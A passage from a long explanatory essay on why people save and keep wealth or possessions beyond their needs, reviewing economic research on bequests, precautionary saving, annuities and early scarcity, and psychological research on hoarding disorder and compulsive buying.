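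The three rows could describe the same woman at different levels of wealth, since her tastes never change. Carroll concluded that most of us would probably save like the rich if we had their money. To save like this, the woman needs only a mild liking for owning things, provided that it fades more slowly than the pleasure of spending.

The formula treats wealth as an added end, because the person it describes always spends more when she has more. To represent the shopkeeper who never goes to Lisbon, an economist would need a formula in which getting richer makes a person less willing to spend on what the money was for. Carroll's evidence does not require such a formula.

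### One formula, several motives

The calculation is the same whatever her reason for valuing *w*. She may like owning it, the respect it brings, the control it gives her over a company, or the thought of founding a university. Carroll acknowledged that these motives are psychologically very different but "virtually indistinguishable" in data on saving. Only the first is a final desire for wealth, while the others are desires for things that wealth brings. The model can therefore fit the data perfectly even if nobody wants money for its own sake.

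The same problem affects research on inheritance. Economists who study bequests typically add a term similar to Carroll's to the utility function and interpret *w* as what the heirs will receive. Hurd (1986), in *Savings and Bequests*, pointed out that data on wealth alone cannot distinguish a wish to leave bequests from a liking for wealth. A person enjoys wealth while she is alive and her heirs receive it only when she dies, but an economist can adjust the formula for one motive so that it predicts the same behaviour as the other.

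Carroll's formula implies that an estate tax would be a poor way to tell the two motives apart among the wealthy. The tax should discourage a woman who is saving for her heirs more than one who just likes being rich, but the difference would be hard to detect. If the woman with 109 cares about *w* only for her heirs' sake, and a tax will take 80 per cent of it, she would spend about 10.2 instead of 10.

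Carroll also faced the economist Joan Robinson's more general objection that utility theory is circular, because anyone can explain any behaviour by assuming that people like it. He agreed that his formula needed support from outside the data it was built to fit, and looked for it in what rich people have said about themselves. The oil tycoon H. L. Hunt called money "just a way of keeping score", and Cornelius Vanderbilt said that giving away the surplus meant giving away control.

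These remarks support the view that the rich want something other than more spending, but Hunt seems to have wanted to win and Vanderbilt to stay in charge. Andrew Carnegie is a better candidate for someone who wanted to acquire wealth for its own sake, because he promised himself he would retire at a certain level of wealth and then kept going. Yet he later gave away over 90 per cent of his fortune, so he can't have been very attached to keeping it.

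### The cost of a long old age

Old people have good reasons to be careful with money. Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2020) report in *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving* that between a third and a half of older Americans will spend time in a nursing home, and that a private room cost $92,000 a year on average in 2016. Four years there would use up most of $400,000 in savings. De Nardi, French and Jones found in *Why Do the Elderly Save?* that medical costs rise quickly with age and income. They concluded that for many single retirees, the risk of living long and needing expensive care matters more than the wish to leave bequests.

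These motives are hard to separate by looking at bank balances, because the same money can serve both. A widow with $200,000 set aside can spend it on care if she needs to, and otherwise her daughter will inherit it. Ameriks and colleagues therefore asked 1,241 single clients of the investment company Vanguard, all aged at least 55, to make choices that would distinguish the two motives. In one question, people divided a sum between a bequest and their own spending at a time when they would need help with things like bathing and eating. Many who had $100,000 to divide put nearly all of it towards care, and many left nothing to their heirs even when they had $200,000.

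The researchers used the answers and data on the clients' wealth to estimate a model of saving, then removed one motive at a time from it. De Nardi and colleagues did something similar with their survey of retirees.

| Removed from the model | Retirees' average wealth, De Nardi and colleagues | Average bequest, De Nardi and colleagues | Average bequest, Ameriks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to leave bequests | −15% | −44% | −33% |
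| Medical costs, or the special value of spending when in need of care | −3% | +14% | −40% |
| Both | −43% | −70% | −53% |

The middle row compares two different experiments. De Nardi and colleagues removed the medical bills, which made people richer and left them with more to pass on. Ameriks and colleagues kept the bills but assumed that people don't value spending any more when they need care than when they are well.

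The averages also hide a large difference between rich and poor. In De Nardi's model, abolishing medical costs cuts wealth by 60 per cent a quarter of the way up the distribution, but by less than 1 per cent three-quarters of the way up. Most households save more for medical costs than for bequests, but richer households and couples, who own most of the wealth, save more for bequests.

In De Nardi's model, removing both motives has a much larger effect than the separate effects would suggest, because either motive can sustain the saving without the other. If the widow stops worrying about care, she can still save to leave money to her daughter. (In Ameriks and colagues' model, by contrast, removing both motives has a smaller effect than the two separate effects added together.) A love of wealth could also sustain saving when the other motives are gone. If the widow also likes having $200,000,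 she might go on saving almost as before without either the worry or the wish to leave a bequest.

The Vanguard survey could not have detected a wish to keep money for its own sake, because its question about bequests allowed the money to go only to care or to heirs. Even with both of those motives removed, Ameriks and colleagues' model still predicts an average bequest of $235,000, compared with $505,000 originally. But people in the model do not know when they will die, and many die before they have spent their savings, so the remaining $235,000 is not evidence of a love of wealth.

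### Why a pension is easier to spend

A retiree can insure against outliving her savings by buying an *annuity*, a contract in which an insurer takes a lump sum and pays her an income until she dies. Annuities are a real but partial version of the guarantee imagined for the shopkeeper. If people kept their savings only because they feared running out, annuities ought to be popular, but few retirees buy them.

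People who don't buy annuities don't necessarily love their savings. Insurers price annuities for the people most likely to buy them, who tend to expect long lives, so annuities are a poor bargain for many others. An annuity also can't provide $100,000 at once for an operation. Carroll noted that the richest 1 per cent of older households held only about 10 per cent of their wealth in a form that paid out for life, compared with 55 per cent for the average household, counting homes and Social Security, the American state pension. But Social Security benefits are capped, so they are bound to be a small part of a large fortune.

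In *Retirees Spend Lifetime Income, Not Savings*, Blanchett and Finke (2025) studied 2,500 American households with at least $100,000 in financial assets. They estimated that retirees spend about 80 per cent of income guaranteed for life, but only about half of their wages and investment income. Couples aged 65 spent about 2 per cent of their savings a year, half of what a popular rule of thumb allows. Researchers can't trace spending to a particular source of money, so these estimates come from comparing households with different mixes of income and savings.

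People who love to see a large balance would behave this way, because spending a pension doesn't reduce the balance, but so would people who are afraid of running out. Blanchett and Finke (2024) explained that a rational, cautious retiree without an annuity will spend less each year than one with a fairly priced annuity, since her money may have to last until she is 100. Someone who grew up poor may be even more cautious.

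Some of the details fit fear of running out better than love of money. Among couples aged 65 to 69 with between $100,000 and $500,000 in financial assets, those with over $50,000 a year of lifetime income spent 6 per cent of their retirement accounts annually, while those with $25,000 to $35,000 spent only 2.7 per cent. People who loved having savings would have less reason to spend them if a large pension already covered their bills, although couples with large pensions may also have more expensive tastes.

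American law also requires people to withdraw money from certain retirement accounts once they reach a given age. Between the ages of 65 and 80, the share of these accounts that couples spent each year rose from 2.0 to 3.8 per cent, while the share of their other savings that they spent rose from 2.1 to 3.3 per cent. Retirees don't have to spend what they withdraw, so anyone determined to keep the money could move it to another account. The difference is small, but it suggests that some people are merely reluctant to draw on their savings and will spend the money once it arrives like income.

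Wording also affects whether people prefer an annuity. Blanchett and Finke cite a 2008 experiment in which 21 per cent preferred one when researchers framed the goal as accumulating wealth, and 72 per cent when they framed it as having an income. A collector would be unlikely to part with his stamps because someone described the offer differently. As with the volunteers who earned too many jokes, many people seem not to have considered what the money was for until someone reminded them.

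But fear of medical bills can't be the whole explanation. Blanchett and Finke also cite research from Iceland, where public healthcare is comprehensive, showing that retirees there often avoid selling assets even though their income has fallen. In a 2023 American survey, 49 per cent of retirees said they would try to maintain their assets, 27 per cent said they would try to increase them, and only 7 per cent planned to spend them down. Those who want their savings to grow sound a little like the shopkeeper, but we can't tell their reasons from these figures.

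Blanchett and Finke recommend turning more savings into lifetime income. Their publisher promotes lifetime income, and Blanchett works for the investment business of the insurer Prudential Financial. These ties are a reason for more caution about the recommendation than about the data.

### Heirs, and people who have none

If people hold on to money for their children, those without children should spend theirs faster. Hurd tested this with a survey that followed about 11,000 American households from 1969 to 1979. Excluding homes, the wealth of retired households fell by 27 per cent over the ten years, after adjusting for inflation. It fell by 28 per cent for those with living children and 24 per cent for those without. With homes included, the overall fall was 14 per cent, because some unspent wealth is in homes that people don't want to leave.

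The childless households were richer to begin with, so Hurd also compared households with similar wealth and pensions. Couples with children saved at a higher rate than childless couples in only 33 of 80 comparisons. Single people with children saved at a higher rate than those without in 42 of 80, about what chance would produce. Hurd concluded that there was no evidence of a bequest motive. De Nardi and colleagues, using data from decades later, also found that having children made little difference to how retirees' wealth changed.

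Kopczuk and Lupton (2007), in *To Leave or Not to Leave*, objected that childless people may also want to leave money to someone. They inferred who was holding back from how much elderly single people spent, given their wealth, income and life expectancy. They estimated that about three-quarters behaved as if they had a bequest motive, whether or not they had children, and spent about 25 per cent less as a result. By their estimate, this motive accounted for about half of the wealth that elderly single people would leave, and the rest would be left because they died before spending it.

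But Kopczuk and Lupton acknowledged that their method could not distinguish a bequest motive from other reasons for holding wealth, such as status. *The spirit of capitalism and savings behavior* suggests that parents and childless people save alike because both value wealth itself. Hurd's result and Kopczuk and Lupton's are both compatible with this explanation.

People's stated reasons for saving give this suggestion some support. In a 1992 survey that Carroll analysed, only 4 per cent of the richest households put leaving an inheritance among their five main reasons for saving. Eight wealthy people spent three hours discussing why they saved, and none of them mentioned leaving an inheritance. Blanchett and Finke cite a higher figure for retirees, 25 per cent, but that is still far below the three-quarters who act as if they want to leave money. However, the 1992 survey included many people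 of working age, who might think of retirement first. A retiree can also be glad that her nephew will get what she doesn't need without counting that as a reason to save.

Carroll also found that essentially none of the wealthy elderly people without children said they had spent more than their income in the past year, compared with 23 per cent of those with children. A love of wealth should be easiest to see in people who have no children to leave money to, although they may want to leave it to charities or other relatives.

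The clearest sign that some people save for heirs is the drop in a couple's wealth when one spouse dies. De Nardi and colleagues found that this drop averages $160,000. Medical and funeral bills explain part of it, but most of it is money that goes to people other than the surviving spouse. The survivor could have had that money, so these couples evidently wanted someone else to have it. *Savings after retirement* (2022), a survey of the research, concludes that there is considerable evidence that people save both as a precaution and to leave bequests, and that economists know less about the role of housing.

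### How much is left to explain?

No model that economists have fitted to retirees includes love of wealth as a separate motive. If that motive exists, most of its effect is probably counted as a desire to leave bequests. That estimated desire accounts for between a third and just over half of what people leave, depending on the study, and for about 15 per cent of retirees' wealth in De Nardi's model. Love of wealth for its own sake could explain anywhere from none to all of these amounts.

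Even 15 per cent is not a firm upper limit, because it is the effect of removing the bequest motive while people still face medical costs. Once those costs are gone, removing the bequest motive reduces wealth by a further 39 per cent of its original level. De Nardi and colleagues also assumed that people would retire with the same savings in every case, so their figures leave out any effect of these motives on saving during working life. However, the money that goes to children when the first parent dies is a good reason to think that much of the bequest motive is a real wish to leave money to others. A desire for wealth as an end in itself therefore probably explains only a modest part of what ordinary retirees leave unspent, but nobody has measured how much.

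Neither nursing care nor a long life could use up a billion dollars, so these needs leave far more of the wealth of the very rich unexplained. Ameriks and colleagues' model underestimates wealth by 10 to 15 per cent even at the 90th percentile of their Vanguard clients, who are far from being billionaires. They attribute this to features missing from the model. These could include a love of wealth, the wish to keep control of a company, or the wish to give the money away later, as some billionaires have pledged to do.

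The best way to separate these motives would be to study people like the dying shopkeeper, who have no heirs, no cause to support and no further need for the money. Such people are hard to find. When Carroll combined four national surveys, he had too few wealthy, elderly and childless households even to estimate how their wealth changed with age.

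## Does early scarcity leave a lasting habit of saving or hoarding?

A common explanation for why some old people won't spend money is that they grew up poor. Someone who went without as a child in the 1930s, for example, might still wash out plastic bags sixty years later despite owning their home outright. Allport's miser likewise learned thrift in poverty and kept the habit after escaping it.

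Even if early poverty did make a woman thrifty, she could be saving for different reasons. She may believe that bad times will return, in which case her savings serve the same purpose as before, even if her fear is out of date. Her tastes may have changed, so that she now values thrift or having money for its own sake. Or she may wash and reuse bags just out of habit. Saving has outlived its purpose only in the last two cases.

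### Depression babies and the stock market

The best-known research on this question is mainly about willingness to hold shares and offers little evidence on how much people save. In *Depression Babies*, the economists Malmendier and Nagel used surveys of American households' finances going back to the 1960s. For each household, they looked up the yearly returns on shares and government bonds since the head of the household was born. They tested whether a weighted average of those returns predicted how willing people said they were to take financial risks, whether they owned shares or bonds, and how much of their money they put into shares.

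Malmendier and Nagel tracked how the gap in share ownership between old and young changed over time, because a single comparison of the two groups would have mixed up experience and age. In the 1960s, older people had lived through the Depression, while the young had seen mostly good years. By the early 1980s, the young had the worse average experience, and their share ownership had fallen relative to that of older people. This let the researchers control for age and survey year, as well as income and wealth.

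American shares lost about 36 per cent of their real value in 2008. Malmendier and Nagel estimated that this loss would reduce the proportion of people who own shares by about 6 percentage points among 30-year-olds, from roughly 20 per cent, and by about 3 points among 60-year-olds.

The caution people learned was quite specific. Poor returns on either shares or bonds put them off that investment but not the other. If hard times had made people generally timid, or fond of money for itself, they should have been put off both. The published version of *Depression Babies* also reports that people who had experienced low share returns expected lower ones in future, which is consistent with their caution coming from a changed belief about returns.

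### How much does childhood count?

The same research gives a surprising answer about childhood. Malmendier and Shen (2019), in *Scarred Consumption*, a later study of household spending, set out the rule for weighting a person's past. If she is now *t* years old, a year in which she was *a* years old gets the weight

$$w = \frac{a^{\lambda}}{1^{\lambda} + 2^{\lambda} + \dots + t^{\lambda}}$$

λ controls how much recent years outweigh distant ones. Earlier estimates of it are close to 1, so each year counts roughly in proportion to the person's age at the time.

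A woman born in 1925 was between 5 and 14 during the 1930s. When she is 60, this rule weights each year of her life in proportion to her age at the time. Her ten Depression years contribute 95 of the total weight of 1,830, or about 5 per cent, while her most recent ten contribute 555, or about 30 per cent. Most of the Depression's effect on her should therefore have faded. Malmendier and Nagel likewise calculated that most of the effect of the 2008 crash on a 30-year-old would fade within 30 years.

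The rule can't detect a special period in early life, however, because it makes the weights rise or fall steadily with age. *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2024) reviewed a wide range of research on recessions, wars and other upheavals and concluded that the effects are stronger and last longer when people experience them as young adults. Some psychologists put the most impressionable years between 18 and 25. If so, the Depression had the strongest lasting effect on people looking for their first jobs, rather than on small children.

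### Spending after unemployment

Malmendier and Shen studied thrift more directly, using a survey that questioned the same American families every two years from 1999 to 2013. They measured the unemployment rates that each head of household had lived through, nationally and in their state. They also used a more personal measure, which combined the person's own unemployment over the previous five years with national unemployment rates from earlier years.

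They controlled for income, wealth, age and current unemployment, and compared each household with itself over time, so permanent differences between households could not explain the results. Each figure below is the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in past unemployment.

| Experience | Food spending per year | Total spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rates lived through | −3.3% ($279) | −1.6% ($713) |
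| Own unemployment | −3.7% ($314) | −2.1% ($937) |

Shopping records showed the same frugality. Households with more experience of unemployment used more coupons and bought cheaper versions of the same goods. Households at the 90th percentile of unemployment experience bought 9 per cent more sale items than those at the 10th.

Spending less would be sensible if past unemployment meant lower future income. Malmendier and Shen found no robust link between past unemployment and income up to six years later, but this finding is more convincing for people who had been unemployed themselves than for those who had only lived through high unemployment rates. The first group went on to earn about the same as similar people who had not been unemployed, and had about 1.3 per cent, or $4,500, more wealth ten years later. For the second group, the best estimate is that income was 1.2 per cent lower after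 four years, not far short of the 1.6 per cent cut in their spending. That estimate is imprecise, but some of their caution may have been justified.

People who had lived through more unemployment had become more pessimistic. In a separate survey, those at the 90th percentile of experienced unemployment were about 2 percentage points more likely than those at the 10th to expect their finances to get worse, and about 7 points more likely to say it was a bad time to buy things like furniture and refrigerators.

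Malmendier and Shen also simulated two kinds of consumer. The first judged the risk of losing a job from all the available data. Among these consumers, those who had been unemployed generally spent more than others with the same income and wealth, since someone who earns as much as her colleagues despite losing jobs probably has better long-term prospects. The second kind judged the risk mainly from their own past, and those who had been unemployed spent less, as real households do. A distorted belief about the risk of unemployment is therefore enough to produce this pattern. But the simulation did not include consumers whose tastes had changed, and they might behave in the same way.

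None of this evidence is strictly about early scarcity, because the average head of household was 47 and the personal measure mostly reflects the last few years of adult life.

### Survivors of the Chinese famine

The Great Famine of 1959 to 1961 killed an estimated 30 million people in rural China, so it tests the effects of early scarcity under much harsher conditions than an American recession does. Comparing survivors with younger people would be misleading, because the two groups also differ in age and in the policies they lived under. For example, many who were children in the famine were later sent to work in the countryside, and their children grew up under the one-child policy.

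In *The Great Famine and Household Saving in China*, Chen and de la Rupelle (2016) compared the 2002 saving rates of about 8,000 rural households in 122 counties that had suffered to different degrees. They estimated the famine's severity in each county from the number of people born there during the famine who were still alive in 1990, relative to the number born just before it. The average household saved 24 per cent of its income, and the saving rate was about 5 percentage points higher where the famine had been one standard deviation worse. Controlling for the age of the household head and how strictly the county had enforced the one-child policy made little difference.

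The worst-hit counties might have been unusual before the famine, so Chen and de la Rupelle used causes of the famine that should have had no other connection with saving in 2002. These included floods and droughts in the late 1950s, and irrigation projects, many of them useless, for which zealous officials took farmers away from their fields. When they used only the differences in famine severity that these causes predicted, the effect rose to more than 8 points. The irrigation projects are the weak part of this method, because living under such officials might have taught people not to rely on the government, which would be a good reason to save whether or not they remembered being hungry.

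Households whose oldest member was born after 1962, and so never experienced the famine, also saved more in the counties that had suffered most, although this finding did not hold when the researchers measured income differently. In a 2012 survey, people in those counties were more likely to name thrift as an important quality for children to learn. The link was stronger among those born before or around the time of the famine than among younger people. Parents who teach thrift may have come to value it for itself, but they could also be teaching it because they expect another famine.

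Chen and de la Rupelle use "thrift" to mean patience and prudence. A patient person saves to spend later and a prudent one saves in case things go wrong, so neither trait amounts to wanting savings for their own sake. They also found that the famine's effect was strongest among the poorest households, which looks more like fear of going without than a desire to accumulate money.

The evidence on food waste is more suggestive. *Memory of famine* reports that the worse the famine a head of household had lived through when young, especially in adolescence, the less food the household wasted. These households also tended to save more. Leftover rice won't protect anyone from a famine next year, so a belief that hunger will return doesn't fully explain why people finish it. Disgust at waste or a habit of clearing the plate would explain it.

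Plavsic found that famine survivors spent less on food and had less varied diets more than 40 years later, but this could reflect lasting harm to their health and earnings rather than a habit of saving. In *The Persistent Effect of Famine on Present-Day China*, Sur and Sasaki (2021) studied people on a list of China's richest. They compared how wealth differed between birth years in provinces that suffered heavily with how it differed in provinces that suffered less. They estimated that the famine reduced the wealth of those born during it by 30 to 52 per cent, and found no such effect for those born in the three years before or after. This separates the effect of famine from those of age and national policy better than comparing counties alone does, but wealth depends on earnings and inheritance as well as saving.

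### Hunt's underfed rats

In animal experiments, researchers can choose which animals go hungry. In 1941 the psychologist J. McVicker Hunt underfed some young rats for about two weeks shortly after weaning, while their littermates ate freely. All the rats then had plenty of food until adulthood. When Hunt later put them on short rations for a few days and gave them access to food pellets, the rats underfed in infancy hoarded about two and a half times as many pellets as their littermates. Rats first underfed when about a week older did not show the effect.

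The two groups hoarded about the same amount until they were put on short rations as adults. Early hunger seems to have made the rats respond more strongly to a new shortage. It did not make them hoard for life even when food was plentiful, as the Depression child is supposed to do. Because the rats hoarded more when food was short, their hoarding still served its original purpose.

Hunt and three colleagues reported the effect again in 1947, but later attempts gave mixed results. Guerra was still studying the question in 1973, in *The effect of preweaning infantile food deprivation on hoarding in adult rats*. In a typical test, an alley connects the rat's cage to a supply of food, and the experimenter counts how many pellets the rat carries back in half an hour or a day. Guerra noted that rats hoard in this test even when they are well fed, though hunger makes them hoard more. A difference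 between two groups could therefore reflect how hungry the rats are on the day as well as how they were fed in infancy.

Hoarding can also fall once a shortage ends. Bentley (1967) describes an experiment by Gross and Cohn in which rats hoarded more normal pellets after five or six weeks on a diet without vitamin B. After about seven weeks back on normal food, all 12 rats hoarded significantly less than they had at the end of the deprivation.

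### Did people who hoard grow up poor?

In 1993 the psychologists Randy Frost and Rachel Gross compared people who hoarded with people who did not, and found no evidence of a link with material deprivation. Such a link would be expected if early scarcity caused hoarding disorder, a lasting difficulty discarding possessions. The hoarders did buy extra things to avoid running out, and carried more "just-in-case" items in their pockets, bags and cars, so they evidently worried about running short. They also had more close relatives who saved excessively, so some may have inherited the tendency or learned it at home.

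A later clinical study, *Stressful life events and material deprivation in hoarding disorder*, again found no link between hoarding and material deprivation. It found that people who hoarded had been through more traumatic and stressful events than people who did not, even after controlling for depression and obsessive-compulsive symptoms. The more such events they reported, the worse their hoarding was. Of the people who hoarded, 52 per cent connected the start of their hoarding with a stressful time, though those who had begun in early childhood were less likely to do so.

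These histories rely on memory, and people with a distressing problem may search their past for a cause. But that should have made a link with poverty easier to find, since poverty is the familiar explanation. Few people in such studies are likely to have lived through a famine, so extreme hunger could still have an effect that ordinary hardship doesn't.

### When scarcity makes people spend

Early scarcity could also have the opposite effect to the one in the Depression story, because someone who grows up in a harsh and unpredictable place may learn that the future is unreliable and that it is better to take what is available now. Griskevicius, Ackerman and colleagues (2013) tested this in *When the Economy Falters, Do People Spend or Save?* In their first experiment, as described in TIME's *How Scarcity Leads to Spending*, 168 people saw pictures of either the recession, such as foreclosure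 signs and long unemployment lines, or natural scenes. After reminders of hard times, people who had grown up poorer became more impulsive and took more risks, while those who had grown up better off became more careful.

In both Hunt's rats and the people from poorer homes, a difference that began early in life appeared only when scarcity returned. The rats stored more, but the people did the opposite, wanting their rewards sooner.

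This evidence is fragile. The method resembles the money-priming experiments that other laboratories could not repeat. Griskevicius's group had earlier reported a similar split between people from richer and poorer homes after reminders of death, but in 2017 Gillian Pepper and colleagues tried three times to reproduce it with British participants and failed each time. Those failures involved a different reminder, so they do not refute the recession result, but they are a good reason not to rely on it.

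### Belief, taste or habit?

Giuliano and Spilimbergo report that beliefs and preferences are very hard to separate in this kind of data, because most survey questions mix the two. Malmendier and Nagel did not try to separate them. Brain science is unlikely to do so either. In an overview of the research, Malmendier points out that experience changes the strength of connections between brain cells, but this would be true whether a person had acquired a new fear or a new taste.

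Malmendier and Shen come closest to testing for habit. They checked whether a household's earlier spending explained its later spending and found no significant effect, while past unemployment still mattered. But economists use "habit" to mean that people get used to a standard of living and suffer if they fall below it, not that they keep up a routine like washing out plastic bags. A routine of using coupons, learned while out of work, could still explain some of the frugality Malmendier and Shen observed.

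Belief is the best-supported explanation for the Americans, since their expectations changed along with their behaviour. The Chinese evidence leaves more room for taste and habit, mainly because of the findings on food. In both countries, the researchers took data on attitudes from one survey and data on saving from another, so they could not check whether the people who were pessimistic or valued thrift were the ones who saved.

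A better study would ask the same people how likely they think another famine is and how much they save. Suppose two women have the same income, health and family, and both think another famine is very unlikely, but the one from a county where people starved still saves more. Her beliefs about famine would be a poor explanation for the difference. If she had since moved to a city and found new ways to save there, habit would also be a poor explanation.

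## What do hoarding disorder and compulsive buying show?

Hoarding disorder and compulsive buying are the psychiatric conditions in which people most obviously acquire things they never use. People with hoarding disorder can't part with their things, even those that cost them nothing. Compulsive buyers crave buying and often lose interest in what they bought soon after they get it home.

### Who has hoarding disorder?

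Clinicians used to consider hoarding a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have unwanted thoughts and repeat actions such as washing or checking. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association made it a separate diagnosis in DSM-5, the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual. *Temporal Discounting of Money and Face Masks During the COVID-19 Pandemic* sets out the main criteria. The person has lasting difficulty parting with possessions, "regardless of their actual value". Things pile up until she can't use her rooms as intended, such as the kitchen for cooking. This causes her significant distress or interferes with her work, social life or another important part of her life. *The developmental origins of hoarding disorder in adolescence* (Ivanov, Mataix-Cols and colleagues, 2020) adds that she feels a need to save the things and that discarding them distresses her.

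These criteria don't require her to actively acquire things. Clinicians record that separately, by adding "with excessive acquisition" to the diagnosis. Most adults with the disorder do acquire too much, and those who do tend to be more severely affected. But *Prevalence, Comorbidity and Heritability of Hoarding Symptoms in Adolescence*, a survey of Swedish twins aged 15, found excessive acquisition in only 38 per cent of those with serious hoarding symptoms. Teenagers have little money, which may be part of the reason. A house can also fill up slowly with gifts, free items and inheritances if she discards nothing.

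Ivanov and colleagues put the prevalence of hoarding disorder at about 2.5 per cent of working-age people. *Hoarding Symptoms Are Not Exclusive to Hoarders* gives a range from 2.3 per cent in younger age groups to 6.2 per cent in older ones. Some of this increase may be because clutter takes time to accumulate. When the Swedish researchers dropped the clutter requirement, the proportion of teenagers who qualified rose from 2.0 to 3.7 per cent, because many already had difficulty discarding things but had not yet accumulated clutter.

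According to *Attitudes to possessions in emerging adults* (2025), hoarding begins on average in late adolescence and gets worse with time. But early symptoms often go away. *Diagnostic progression to hoarding disorder* (2026) followed 45 adolescents who showed hoarding behaviour but did not have the disorder. Four years later, 19 had developed it, 9 were much the same and 17 no longer had symptoms.

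### Reasons for keeping things

The most influential explanation of hoarding, Frost and Hartl's *A cognitive-behavioral model of compulsive hoarding* (1996), attributes it to difficulty processing information, problems with emotional attachment, mistaken beliefs about possessions, and avoidance.

Suppose a woman has a week's newspapers to sort. She can't decide which articles matter, and she believes she will need one of them some day and that losing it would be her fault. Throwing the papers out would upset her, so she puts them on a pile and feels better. The relief makes her more likely to do the same next week. Because she keeps the papers, she never finds out how little she would have missed them. Similarly, the saver who never tries to spend her money can't learn that it has lost its value.

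The American Psychiatric Association's *Hoarding* describes a woman who gave several reasons for keeping things. She saved hundreds of toilet roll tubes because discarding them seemed wasteful and she was sure somebody, perhaps an art teacher, could use them. Parting with some things felt like "losing that day in my life", and she feared that if she lost too much there would be nothing left of her. She kept bottle caps because she liked their shapes, colours and textures.

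Only the tubes look like a means that has outlived its purpose. She wanted the bottle caps for their own sake, but they had never been a means to anything else she wanted, so no means had turned into an end. The things that held her memories were more like the ring in Tenen's example, which mattered because it connected its owner with something else.

Avoiding waste seems to be the most common motive among people who hoard, and it always involves saving a thing for some use. The woman had not given up on somebody using the tubes, but had put it off, as Carroll's tailor put off collecting his debt. Because she had set no date, she would never have to admit that the art teacher wasn't coming. We don't know what she would have done if an art teacher had asked for the tubes. If she would have happily handed them over, she still wanted them as a means, however unrealistic her plan, but if she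 would have found some reason to refuse, the art teacher was an excuse for keeping them.

Psychiatric News' *Hoarding* raises the question of whether such attachments are the core of the problem or rationalisations of it. People who hoard appear sincere. *Can Occupational Therapy Address the Occupational Implications of Hoarding?* reports that they reject the word "clutter" and describe their things as valuable and meaningful. They also get some pleasure from their possessions, according to *From the Cluttered Room to the Full Hard Drive* (2026). But someone who sincerely believes that she keeps tubes for an art teacher can still be wrong about her motives.

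Whatever the motive, keeping everything eventually defeats the purpose of keeping it. A man who saves old pans in case he needs them can't cook with them if they cover the stove. That comes close to meeting the sacrifice test, because he is giving up the use of his kitchen to keep things he meant to use in it. He would not describe it that way, though, since he still expects to clear the kitchen and cook.

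### Fifty pieces of junk mail

In 2012 the psychologist David Tolin and his colleagues scanned the brains of 43 people with hoarding disorder, 31 with OCD and 33 with neither while they decided what to throw away. Scientific American's *Brain Scans of Hoarders Reveal Why They Never De-Clutter* explains that participants brought unsorted papers from home, such as newspapers and junk mail. The researchers mixed 50 of each person's papers with 50 of their own and showed them to the person in the scanner. Participants pressed a button to keep or discard each one, and later saw the discarded papers go into a shredder. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the research, adds that they had six seconds for each decision.

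People with hoarding disorder discarded fewer of their own 50 papers than people with OCD, who discarded about 37 on average, and people with neither condition, who discarded about 40. NIMH's *Brain hubs boil when hoarders face pitching their own stuff* reports that the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, two brain regions that help people pick out what is important, were too active when people with hoarding disorder considered their own papers and not active enough when they considered the researchers' papers. These differences were related to how severe their hoarding was and how indecisive they felt.

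The experiment fits Frost and Hartl's view that the trouble lies in making decisions about one's own things. If people who hoard simply loved old paper, or struggled with every decision, it should not have mattered so much whose paper it was. Despite the magazine's headline, the experiment does not explain "why they never de-clutter", because the brain activity could as easily be a result of the distress as a cause of it. A scan also cannot show whether someone wants a newspaper for the articles or just wants to have it.

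In *Waitlist-Controlled Trial of Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Hoarding Disorder*, Steketee, Frost and colleagues tested a therapy based on the model against a waiting list. This is a fairly weak comparison, because people on a waiting list don't get a therapist's attention and encouragement. *Attitudes to possessions in emerging adults* describes the gains from current treatments as modest, with better results in younger people. Hsee's volunteers stopped earning too many jokes as soon as someone asked how many they wanted. If people hoarded only because they had lost sight of what their things were for, hoarding ought to be much easier to treat than it is.

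### Buying things and not using them

*Buying-shopping disorder* (Müller, Brand and colleagues, 2019) describes people who feel irresistible urges to shop, and who buy things they don't need or can't afford. They rarely or never use most of what they buy, and instead hide it, store it, give it away, throw it out or forget about it.

The condition has no official criteria, but Müller, Laskowski and colleagues (2021), in *Proposed diagnostic criteria for compulsive buying-shopping disorder*, have proposed some. In summary, the person persistently:

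- has intrusive or irresistible urges, cravings or preoccupations about buying
- has less control over buying
- buys too many things without using them for their intended purposes
- uses shopping to manage his or her feelings
- suffers harm in important areas of life because of it
- has emotional and mental symptoms after stopping
- carries on, or buys even more, despite the harm.

These criteria came from a Delphi study, a survey that researchers repeat after showing the experts how the whole group answered. Laskowski, Trotzke and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of clinicians’ and researchers’ ratings of proposed diagnostic criteria*, report that 138 experts from 35 countries took part in the first round and 102 in the second. A criterion needed 75 per cent agreement. Clinicians and researchers gave similar answers. The study shows that the experts agree, but most of them had published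 on compulsive buying and so may have learned what it looks like from the same papers. Seeing the group's answers also encourages people to agree.

ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, mentions compulsive buying-shopping disorder only as an example of "other specified impulse control disorders", under the code 6C7Y. DSM-5 doesn't list it as a disorder. *Impulsivity and compulsivity in compulsive buying* (2025) cites pooled estimates that it affects about 4.9 per cent of adults and 8.3 per cent of university students. These figures are uncertain because the condition has no agreed criteria, so they depend on where researchers set the threshold.

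Compulsive buyers typically enjoy shopping at first. Later they increasingly shop to escape bad moods, and then feel guilt and regret. Müller and colleagues explain this change using Robinson and Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking. People learn to associate shops and adverts with the pleasure of buying, and these cues can keep triggering cravings even after buying has become harmful. In a brain-imaging study that Müller and colleagues describe, compulsive buyers had more activity in a reward region than other people when they saw pictures of products. When they also saw the price, they had less activity in the insula than other people, which the researchers interpreted as a weaker response to cost.

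These people may care what they buy. Müller and colleagues describe an intense but temporary desire to own a particular product at once. A woman may want the green coat in a shop window, buy it, and never take it out of its bag. She no longer wants the coat, but she still has her reason for shopping, which was mainly to feel better. Shopping is normally a means of getting things to use, but for her it has become a means of managing her mood, so its purpose has changed without its becoming an end in itself. It is closer to an added end in the early stage, when she enjoys shopping and also wears what she buys.

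Many compulsive buyers have no trouble throwing things out. Varvaras, Schaar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 81 patients with compulsive buying for *To hoard or not to hoard purchased items* and found that 17 also had hoarding disorder. Most of the 17 mainly hoarded things they had bought. An older estimate was that about half of compulsive buyers who seek treatment also hoard, but earlier research tended to rely on questionnaires, which may have counted milder cases. The patients with both conditions had more clutter and more difficulty discarding than the others, but their buying symptoms were no worse, as one would expect if acquiring and keeping things are largely separate problems.

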